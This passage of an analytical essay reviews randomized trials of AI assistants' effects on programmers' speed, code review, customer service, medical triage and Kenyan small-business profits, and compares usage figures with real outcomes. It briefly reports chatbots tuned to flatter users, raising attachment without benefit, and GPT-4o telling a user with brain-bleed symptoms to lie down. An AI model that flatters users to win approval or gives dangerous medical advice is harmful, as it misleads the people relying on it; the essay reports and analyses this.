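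The most popular version was moderately friendly, with a λ of 0.5, and people liked the friendliest one less. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that extra flattery put users off. But attachment also peaked at 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as their model at a λ of 0.28. A company that followed users' preferences would therefore have had reason to make its chatbot friendlier, and its users would probably have become more attached without being any better off.

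## Software developers working with and without AI

In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took longer with AI but believed that it had saved them time. They made this mistake even though programmers seem better placed than many chatbot users to judge whether AI helps them, since they know when a task is finished and roughly how long it took. People who follow a chatbot's advice about a quarrel, for example, can't know how things would have gone otherwise.

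METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran that trial. It has since tried two other approaches, largely because developers have become reluctant to work without AI.

### A coin toss for every task

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The developers earned $150 an hour with or without AI.

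The trial ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks of about two hours each. When developers were allowed to use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They could still work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

Because every developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers mattered much less than in a trial that compares two groups. The tasks were also listed before they were randomly assigned, so using AI could not change what counted as a task. Many earlier studies counted pieces of finished code, and developers with AI can score higher on that measure just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

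The tasks still varied in length, so the researchers adjusted for the forecasts. In simplified form, if T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't, they estimated

log T = a + b × A + c × log F.

The percentage change in time due to AI is then e^b − 1. The estimate was a 19 percent increase, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Comparing average times directly gave a 34 percent increase, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly longer, according to the developers' own forecasts.

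### Slower, but convinced they were faster

| Source | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39 percent less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38 percent less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24 percent less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20 percent less |
| Measured result | 19 percent more |

A task that would take these developers 100 minutes without AI would take them about 119 minutes with it, but they would believe it had taken 80.

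The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged the effect of AI. A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long it would have taken under the other condition.

Screen recordings suggest another reason. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some also said that working with AI took less effort. Easier work may feel shorter, though the trial didn't measure effort. A developer could also reasonably prefer easier work even if it took longer.

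Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their code very well. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. Its output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Most of these causes would affect someone starting a small program from scratch much less.

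Another possible cause is that participants used AI more than usual because they were in a study about it. Those who said they had done so slowed down about as much as the others, but such comparisons among 16 people are weak evidence.

Becker and colleagues measured the slowdown in developers who knew their projects unusually well and were using early-2025 tools, so it is not an estimate of how today's AI affects programmers. They warned at the time that more reliable or faster models could speed up even these developers.

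### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a whole task with little supervision.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result is statistically significant, and METR called the data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect.

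The main problem was that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. A growing share of developers were unwilling to do that, and they were probably the ones who expected most from AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

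Which developers join a trial, and which tasks they submit, can matter a lot. In an invented example, three developers each have work that would take 20 hours by hand. Ana refuses to join the trial. Ben has ten two-hour tasks. AI would halve the time for four of them, but he holds back three of those four. Carla submits all her tasks.

| Developer | Time AI would save on all their work | Work submitted to the trial | Time AI would save on submitted work |
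|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 of 20 hours | None | None |
| Ben | 4 of 20 hours | 14 hours | 1 of 14 hours |
| Carla | 1 of 20 hours | 20 hours | 1 of 20 hours |
| Together | 15 of 60 hours (25 percent) | 34 hours | 2 of 34 hours (6 percent) |

The coin toss gives the right answer, 6 percent, for the 34 hours of submitted work, but that figure is far too low for all the work the three developers do. Recruiting more people like Ben and Carla would make the estimate more precise without fixing this problem. The study of a two-week break from ChatGPT had a similar limitation, since the people who needed AI most presumably didn't sign up.

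In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used METR's data to estimate roughly how much missing tasks and developers could have affected the results. In the data, AI reduced the time tasks took by 6 percent overall, by 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5 percent on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing and that these resembled the most favorable cases in the data, which raised the estimated saving to about 20 percent.

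TFD's assumptions favor a large effect, but the true effect could still exceed 20 percent because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data. For example, a task that takes 2 hours instead of 20 is a saving of 90 percent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably kept out more of the developers who dislike working without AI. The pay cut also makes it harder to tell how much of the new reluctance comes from better AI, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI are the main cause.

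Unfinished tasks distort the comparison within the trial itself. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers mostly gave up on long tasks, the remaining tasks without AI would be the shorter ones, and AI would seem less helpful than it was.

Agents also make it hard to measure how long a task takes. Suppose a developer has an agent fix one bug while she spends an hour on another. If she records the full hour for each task, she logs two hours for one hour of work, and AI looks slower than it was. If she records only the ten minutes she spent instructing the agent and checking its work, she leaves out any time she lost waiting for it.

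METR thinks its second estimate is probably a lower bound and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The results for returning developers fit that view, because selection would tend to hide an improvement. But only ten developers returned, so the trial is poor evidence of how large the improvement was.

### A newer model against an older one

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had access to AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model extra training.

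Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This design solves several problems of the second trial. Developers who love AI have no reason to stay away, and since everyone gets the same task, no one can hold tasks back. The script's running time measures success without relying on anyone's memory or opinion. Researchers can also see how much people achieve in a fixed amount of working time without asking them to divide their hours between tasks.

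The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't measure how much AI helps compared with working alone. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 instead slows people down as much as the early-2025 tools did in METR's first trial, Fable 5 makes them only 1.5 times as fast. Recruiting a group to work without AI for a single well-paid day may be easier than asking developers to do half their ordinary work that way, and METR has suggested shorter, more intensive trials for this reason.

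A large saving in time can also go with a small difference in results. Suppose people using the older model get a script's running time down to 20 minutes after 4.4 hours of work and to 18 minutes after eight, while people using the newer model reach 18 minutes after 4.4 hours. The second group has worked 1.8 times as fast, but after 4.4 hours its script takes only 10 percent less time to run than the first group's. Whether 3.6 hours of work matter more than two minutes of running time depends on how often someone will run the script.

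An agent trying to speed up a script can time it after each change and get a clear score, but much of a programmer's job, such as working out what a customer needs, has no such score. A pilot on one task therefore shows that the method can work, but not how much better Fable 5 is in general.

### When the work itself changes

All three METR designs measure how fast people do given tasks. But people with AI may choose different tasks, and working faster may not increase the value of their work proportionally. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the gain in value.

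Suppose a developer used to spend her 40-hour week fixing bugs, which AI doesn't help with. With AI, she spends 36 hours on bugs and 4 hours making charts that would have taken 40 hours by hand. She didn't make them before because they are worth only as much to her employer as 6 hours of bug fixes.

| Measure | What she does in 40 hours with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | Fixes bugs at the same speed as before | None |
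| New tasks | Work that would have taken 76 hours by hand | 1.9 times |
| Value | Work worth as much as 42 hours of bug fixes | 1.05 times |

If asked how much faster AI makes her, she could truthfully answer "almost twice as fast". In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, also from May 2026, the median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR sees reasons to doubt that the gain is so large. One is that the developers in 2025 felt faster than they were, and a change in tasks could be another.

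### More code at three companies

Companies have run larger trials that measure what employees produce. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Management Science*) combined experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random selection of developers early access to GitHub Copilot. The experiments took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot suggested the next lines of code as people typed.

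The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting them.

| Company | Increase in pull requests among Copilot users | 95 percent interval | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27 percent | 2 to 53 percent | 64 percent |
| Accenture | 18 percent | −19 to 55 percent | 30 percent |
| Electronics manufacturer | 54 percent | −30 to 138 percent | 6 percent |
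| Combined | 26 percent | 6 to 46 percent | |

Each company's estimate is weighted by 1/SE², where SE is its standard error, so more precise estimates count for more. Microsoft's estimate is the most precise and therefore has most of the weight in the combined figure.

The 26 percent increase applies to developers who took up Copilot because they got access. The intention-to-treat effect, which covers everyone offered access, is smaller because many of them never tried it. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of the treatment group signed up in the first two weeks. After reminders in February 2023, the share reached 42.5 percent. By April, people in the control group were asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the experiment early. Developers' unwillingness to work without AI was already a problem two years before METR's first trial.

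An extra pull request may be extra work or the same work split into smaller pieces. At Microsoft, reviewers' approval rate rose by about 10 percent, which suggests that quality didn't suffer. At Accenture, the success rate of attempts to build the code into a working program fell by 17 percent. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42 percent of the participants. Including that experiment's very imprecise results would lower the combined increase to 21 percent.

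Differences in experience may partly explain why Copilot seemed to help these developers while newer tools slowed down METR's. Less experienced developers gained more in the company experiments, and METR had deliberately recruited people with years of experience on their projects. The choice of outcome may also matter. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, although the tasks took longer, so METR would have reported a large gain if it had counted lines of code.

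Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this would mean coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, if a line of code was still as useful and concise as before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute that conclusion.

### Code waiting for review

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, checked whether extra code leads to more finished software, using records from 718 firms up to March 2026. Firms chose when to adopt AI, so this was not a randomized trial. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes at firms that hadn't yet. If firms that were about to speed up anyway adopted AI first, the estimates would be too favorable to AI.

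After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. The number of tasks that reached working products did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Chen and Stratton found no evidence that the tasks had become longer.

Code review seems to have become the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers made more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers can check 21. If agents raise the number written to 26, the team finishes only one more change a week, and its backlog of unreviewed changes grows by five each week. If the new code also takes longer to check, the team could finish fewer changes than before.

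Each programmer in that team could correctly report writing code 30 percent faster, but the firm would produce only 5 percent more. A trial that randomized individual programmers could miss the problem, because a few participants with agents would hardly lengthen the queue for everyone. Randomizing whole teams would reveal it if each team reviewed its own code.

Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in firms' total staff, but the number of engineers could have fallen by as much as 13.8 percent.

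### Did the customer have to come back?

In customer service, a company can check whether faster work solved the customer's problem. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial from early 2024 at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, with 5,940 customer-service workers who had been in the job for less than a year. About half got an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. They could send, edit or ignore the suggestion, and they used it in about a fifth of their chats.

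| Outcome | Typical level | Effect of access to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | 7.9 percent shorter, or about 3 seconds |
| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | 1.1 percent shorter, or about 5 seconds |
| Customer's rating | 3.46 out of 5 | 0.04 points higher |
| Customer returns with the same problem within three days | 38 percent of chats | No significant change |

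Customers were slightly happier with the chat but just as likely to need another chat later. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave workers no new powers, such as permission to grant refunds the rules didn't allow. It could help them explain a decision sooner and more politely, but not change it.

The effects of access varied widely between workers. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of workers with the lowest ratings before the trial. It lowered ratings by 0.28 points among the fifth with the highest, and made their customers 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant led the highest-rated workers to switch between chats more and keep customers waiting.

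Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme, may exaggerate these differences. Among the lowest-rated workers who got the assistant, the average rating rose by 0.80 points, from 2.18 to 2.98. The estimated effect of the assistant is just as large, even though such workers would normally improve without help. The same tendency would make the best workers seem to get worse.

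A small loss among the best workers is still plausible. *Generative AI at Work*, a non-randomized study of 5,172 support workers, found that quality fell slightly among the most skilled, although workers overall resolved 15 percent more issues per hour.

Such a loss could affect their pay. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes another Taobao experiment, in which workers earned a set amount per resolved chat, multiplied by a quality bonus. On those terms, a typical worker whose chats were 1.1 percent shorter would earn about 1 percent more if enough customers were waiting. A top-rated worker could lose more than that through a lower bonus.

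## Medical and business advice, and the decisions people made

Someone with a bad headache, or a shopkeeper wondering whether to cut prices, has to act on advice before finding out whether it was good. Two randomized trials tested whether chatbots help people make such decisions. In one, researchers at Oxford compared people's decisions with answers doctors had agreed on. In the other, researchers tracked the revenue and profit of small businesses in Kenya.

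### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine they had fallen ill at home. Between August and October 2024, they randomly assigned each adult to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS).

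Each participant worked through one or two of ten scenarios. For each, they chose the level of care the scenario required: self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants got credit if they named any condition on the combined list.

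The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, without a person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 percent | 99.2 percent | 90.8 percent |
| Model mentions one while talking with a participant | 65.7 percent | 67.0 percent | 73.2 percent |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5 percent | Under 34.5 percent | Under 34.5 percent |
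| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7 percent | 48.8 percent | 55.5 percent |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2 percent | Under 44.2 percent | Under 44.2 percent |

The control group named relevant conditions in a little under half of their answers, more often than the people with chatbots. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43 percent of the time, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

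The gap in accuracy between models and users is much smaller for the level of care than for the conditions, because the models weren't very good at choosing the level of care either. A participant who gave the model every detail and followed its recommendation would still have chosen the wrong level of care in about 44 percent of cases.

The trial was preregistered, and dropout was similar in all four groups. Bean and colleagues treated the 600 answers in each group as independent, although most people gave two, so the true uncertainty is probably slightly larger than they report. The bigger limitation is that no participants were ill. Real patients would be more motivated to get the answer right, but they might also be frightened, and they wouldn't have a written description of their symptoms.

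### Where the right answer got lost

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student is at the cinema with friends on a Friday night when he suddenly gets a very severe headache. The doctors wrote it to describe a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can be fatal.

Two participants described this scenario to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

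Bean and colleagues present this as an example of a model giving opposite advice to very similar messages. I think the missing detail matters more than their description suggests, because sudden onset is a classic warning sign of a brain bleed. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. Even without that detail, GPT-4o's advice to lie down was dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

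The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, and nine never did. In a conversation about gallstones, for example, the participant did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

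The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after getting more details. In another, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number, though the participants were in the United Kingdom.

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when working alone and in 69 percent of conversations with participants, but participants named one in only about a third of their final answers. Participants therefore left out about half of the correct suggestions, a larger loss than the drop from 95 to 69 percent.

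One reason is that the models mixed correct suggestions with wrong ones. They mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39 percent were on the list, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The reason the control group did better is less clear. My guess is that a web page about headaches lists the warning signs, so a reader seeing "sudden onset" can recognize a detail they would not have thought to mention. A chatbot that doesn't ask questions can only respond to what the user has typed.

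A developer relying on the usual tests could have missed all this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model got more than 80 percent of the questions on a condition right, but less than 20 percent of its users' answers were right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and had difficulty with different scenarios.

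Users' opinions would also have been a misleading guide to how well GPT-4o had helped them. After the trial, people who had used it were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, although they had been worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

Developers have released much stronger models since this trial. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using those models will also do better.

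Google has tested one possible improvement, having the chatbot interview the user. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The users described their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked for more information, using either standard questions from medical training, such as when the problem started and how severe it is, or questions the model chose itself.

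Each version then listed possible diagnoses. The researchers compared the top five with the diagnosis participants said a health professional had given them. The versions that asked questions were about 28 percent more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. Accuracy was 78 percent with standard questions and 72 percent with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

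This suggests that a chatbot can recover much of what users leave out. But only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and people who see a doctor may differ from those who don't.

The researchers also asked clinicians to make their own lists from the same conversations. Other clinicians, who didn't know who had written which list, judged the chatbot's lists more accurate. But the clinicians who wrote lists could only read the transcripts and couldn't ask the patient anything, so this doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a visit to the doctor.

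Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list but not what people did after reading it. In the Oxford trial, users didn't use about half of the correct suggestions they were given, and a list of five possible diagnoses might make it even harder to pick the right one. A trial could combine the two designs by assigning people to a chatbot that interviews them or one that doesn't, then asking which level of care they would choose.

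### A business adviser on WhatsApp

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested business advice on people with their own money at stake. In 2023 they recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food stands, poultry farms and internet cafes. The median owner was 26 years old and had been in business for a year.

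The researchers gave 322 business owners free use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. It usually replied to a question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one of them. The other 318 owners got business guides from the International Labour Organization as a placebo. When owners later described how they had changed their businesses, only one mentioned the guides.

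The researchers surveyed the owners three times before they got the assistant or the guides and four times in the two months afterwards. Each time, owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month, and the researchers combined these four figures into an index of business performance. Only 3 percent of the owners failed to complete all the later surveys.

| Owners | Effect of access to the assistant | 95 percent interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
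|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 SD higher | 0.06 lower to 0.16 higher | Not significant |
| Weaker businesses (below the median beforehand) | 0.09 SD lower | 0.15 to 0.03 lower | 8 percent lower |
| Stronger businesses (above the median beforehand) | 0.19 SD higher | 0.02 lower to 0.38 higher | 15 percent higher |

In the control group, the standard deviation of each of the four figures was somewhat larger than its average. The interval for all owners is therefore wide, running from a loss of roughly 7 percent to a gain of almost 20 percent, so the average result does not show that the assistant had no effect.

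The evidence that the assistant harmed weaker businesses is better than the evidence that it helped stronger ones. The figures in the table come from the 2024 working paper. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, estimates the loss at nearly 10 percent and reports only that stronger businesses "may have benefited" by over 15 percent. The loss is easier to detect because small businesses' profits vary less in absolute terms, while a few very successful firms can move the average for the stronger half.

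### How far the split was planned

Otis and colleagues registered their plan on August 21, 2023, after the first three surveys and before the first survey of results. They planned to compare owners by earlier business performance, gender and whether they already used ChatGPT often. Only earlier performance made a significant difference. In the online appendix, they correct for making three comparisons, which raises the p-value from 0.01 to 0.03.

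The researchers did not expect the harm to weaker businesses. Most earlier trials had found that AI helps weaker workers most. Regression to the mean can't explain the harm, because weak businesses in the control group would have recovered just as much.

The plan still left some room for choice because it included four versions of the performance index. Two of them used a scale similar to a logarithm, on which the difference between weaker and stronger businesses was least clear. Otis and colleagues emphasize the versions in plain shillings, with good reason, because the logarithm-like scale exaggerates differences among businesses that earned almost nothing. But I would be more confident in the result if it were equally strong in all four versions.

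### Choosing among two dozen suggestions

The explanation for the split is much more tentative. The researchers had registered seven possible mechanisms, such as better management practices or better use of time, but their surveys showed no consistent pattern in any of them. They then analyzed the WhatsApp conversations and what owners wrote about changes to their businesses, an analysis they describe as exploratory.

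Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked about similar topics, sent similar numbers of messages and got similar advice, with an average of about two dozen suggestions each. Both groups seem to have acted on some of it, since they tended to use words from the assistant's advice when they later described what they had changed.

Owners of weaker and stronger businesses seem to have chosen different suggestions from the assistant. Among the weaker businesses, 41 percent of owners in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the assistant raised this by 12 percentage points. It had no such effect among the stronger businesses, whose owners more often described specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet cafe or finding another source of power for blackouts.

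One conversation shows how general advice can go wrong. A milk seller had raised prices because the supplier had, and was losing customers. The assistant's suggestions included giving a free liter to anyone who bought ten. If the seller pays 50 shillings a liter and charges 60, selling ten liters earns a profit of 100 shillings, but giving away an eleventh cuts that to 50. The seller would have to make twice as many of these sales to earn the same profit.

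The owner of a fast-food stand, one of the stronger businesses, was more skeptical. When the assistant suggested unusual dishes, the owner objected that they would cost more and that customers had low or middle incomes. The owner later tried a new special meal and asked for advice before changing the whole menu. These are only two conversations, so they illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

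The explanation also has a problem, because in the control group, owners of stronger businesses mentioned discounts or advertising more often than owners of weaker ones (55 percent against 41 percent). Discounts and advertising therefore can't be bad for businesses in general. They may harm only shops with thin profit margins, but Otis and colleagues did not test whether the owners who cut their prices were the ones who lost money.

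If the explanation is right, the Kenyan and Oxford trials found a similar weakness. In both, the chatbot offered several suggestions of mixed quality, and users had to judge which was right, even though they needed help with that judgment. The Kenyan researchers had warned owners that the advice might be wrong and told them to think before using it, but this evidently did not protect the weaker businesses.

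### When a good decision turns out badly

| | Oxford | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to do about imagined symptoms | How to run one's own business |
| Outcome measure | Agreement with doctors' answers | Self-reported revenue and profit |
| Time of measurement | Right after the conversation | Over the following two months |
| Consequences for participants | None | Their own income |

Profit is close to what a business owner wants from an adviser, and researchers can measure it without asking an expert to decide what the right answer was. But profit also depends on many things besides the owner's decisions, such as the weather, a competitor's prices or a supplier who fails to deliver.

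A good decision can also have a bad result. Suppose a shopkeeper can stock a new product that has a 60 percent chance of earning an extra 10,000 shillings a month and a 40 percent chance of losing 5,000. The average gain is

0.6 × 10,000 − 0.4 × 5,000 = 4,000 shillings.

Stocking the product is a good decision for any shopkeeper who can afford the loss, even though four in ten who do will lose money. Conversely, someone who stays at home with a sudden severe headache and recovers has made a bad decision and been lucky.

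Luck evens out over many people, but a trial that measures profit may need a very large number of them. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of shopkeepers who stock the product from 50 to 60 percent. If stocking it adds an average of 4,000 shillings to a shopkeeper's profit, average profit across the group rises by 400 shillings. Monthly profit in the Kenyan control group had a standard deviation of about 28,000 shillings, so researchers would need more than 75,000 shopkeepers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise in a single survey. They would need about 385 in each group if they recorded whether each shopkeeper stocked the product instead.

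Otis and colleagues reduced the noise by surveying owners repeatedly and adjusting for earlier performance, which made their trial about as precise as a single survey of twice as many people. It was still far too imprecise to detect an improvement in one decision.

### Marking the decision itself

The smaller trial works only if the researchers know which decision is right. In the Oxford trial, doctors determined the right decisions in advance, which matters because people tend to judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly.

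Researchers could similarly assess business advice by asking experienced Kenyan traders to rate the changes that owners planned. The traders would read a description of each business and the planned change, without knowing whether the owner had the assistant or how things turned out. They would probably notice that the milk seller can't afford to give away every eleventh liter, but they might miss things only the owner knows, such as which customers are about to move away. Researchers could check the ratings by testing whether highly rated plans led to higher profits on average in the control group.

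Experts also have to decide how bad each mistake is. A simple count of right answers gives the same score to someone who goes to hospital with a cold, which wastes an evening, and someone who stays at home with a brain hemorrhage, which can be fatal. Bean and colleagues therefore reported separately whether people overestimated or underestimated the urgency. A marking scheme could also deduct more points for dangerous mistakes, as long as the doctors set those deductions before the trial.

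Another approach is to ask people how sure they are. Their confidence is well calibrated if, for example, they are right about 70 percent of the time when they say they are 70 percent sure. If a person gives a probability p of being right, researchers can compute the Brier score,

(p − x)²,

where x is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If the person's true chance of being right is q, the expected score is

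q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

This is lowest when p equals q, so people get the best expected score by stating their honest confidence.

The Brier score can show harm that doesn't appear in a count of right answers. Suppose two groups both choose the right level of care 43 percent of the time, as in the Oxford trial. If everyone in one group is 50 percent sure, their average score is 0.25. If a chatbot has made everyone in the other group 90 percent sure, their average is a worse 0.47. The second group is in more danger, because people who feel sure are less likely to seek a second opinion.

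The Oxford trial showed no sign of such overconfidence. People given GPT-4o or Llama 3 were about as confident in their choice of care as the control group, and people given Command R+ were less confident. With all groups combined, people tended to be more confident when they were right.

Stated confidence is especially useful where experts can't agree on the right decision. Before each change, researchers could ask business owners how likely it is to raise their profit, and later compare the answers with what happened. An adviser that helped owners tell promising ideas from poor ones should improve the owners' Brier scores. Good calibration alone is not enough, because if 43 percent of ideas raise profit, an owner who gives every idea a 43 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but can't use those estimates to choose between them.

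## Which outcome measures reflect users' own goals

Researchers who want to test whether an assistant serves users' own goals have to find out what those goals are. Doctors can agree in advance on what someone with a sudden severe headache should do, but nobody can settle in that way what people should want from an assistant. Developers already have figures on usage and satisfaction, but in most of the trials that allow a comparison, those figures were a poor guide to the outcome.

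| Trial | Usage or satisfaction | Outcome | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Students did not think they had learned less | Lower unaided exam scores | No |
| Li, Liu and Ye | Students used plain GPT-4 more often than the guided version | Higher exam scores with the guided version | No |
| Contractor and Reyes | Two-thirds of students offered AI used it | Higher unaided test scores | Yes |
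| Google and Fab AI | Students rushed to the Gemini lessons, teachers said | Higher mathematics scores | Yes |
| UBC Psychology | More students kept up the chatbot than the journal | Loneliness fell about equally | No |
| Fréget and colleagues | Users found the conversations pleasant | More loneliness | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | People used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day | Slightly less loneliness when they stopped | No |
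| Heinz and colleagues (Therabot) | Users spent about six hours with it | Larger drop in depression than on the waiting list | Yes |
| Rosie trial | Nearly everyone asked it questions | No clear effect on depression | No |
| Angelucci and colleagues (Mindsurf) | Most women had stopped using it after three months | Better mental health over six months | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Higher ratings for the flattering version | Less satisfaction with real social interactions | No |
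| Conlon and Schwardmann | Lower ratings for the more sycophantic version | It brought people's decisions closer together by less | Yes |
| Noy and Zhang | More people were still using ChatGPT two months later | Faster and better writing with its help | Yes |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers believed AI had saved them time | Tasks took longer | No |
| Ni and colleagues | Slightly higher customer ratings | Just as many customers returned with the same problem | No |
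| Bean and colleagues, GPT-4o | Users were more willing to recommend language models | They named relevant conditions less often | No |
| Otis and colleagues | Weaker and stronger businesses sent similar numbers of messages | Weaker businesses lost money, stronger ones may have gained | No |

The two measures disagreed in 12 of the 17 trials, but this doesn't show how often they disagree in general, because some researchers were looking for such gaps and in several trials the control group had no usage to compare. Usage can make a chatbot look either better or worse than it is. Mindsurf looked worse because women stopped opening it, so a developer can't fix the problem by assuming that less use is better.

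### Four meanings of what a user wants

Suppose Tomás, an engineer whose first language is Spanish, writes to clients in English. His "own goals" could mean four different things.

| Meaning | Tomás's case |
|---|---|
| Choices in the moment | He has an assistant write nearly every email |
| Judgment on reflection | On Friday evening he wishes he had written half of them himself |
| Goal stated in advance | In January he wanted to be able to write to clients without help by summer |
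| Standard measure of welfare | His score on a stress questionnaire has improved |

A developer would leave the assistant as it is if they went by the user's choices or his stress score, but would have it comment on his drafts instead of writing them if they went by what he says on Fridays or what he said in January.

None of the four measures is always right. If Tomás becomes a manager in May and no longer writes to clients, his January goal is out of date. His regret on Fridays may be guilt about a shortcut that does him no harm. A stress questionnaire contains no question about his English.

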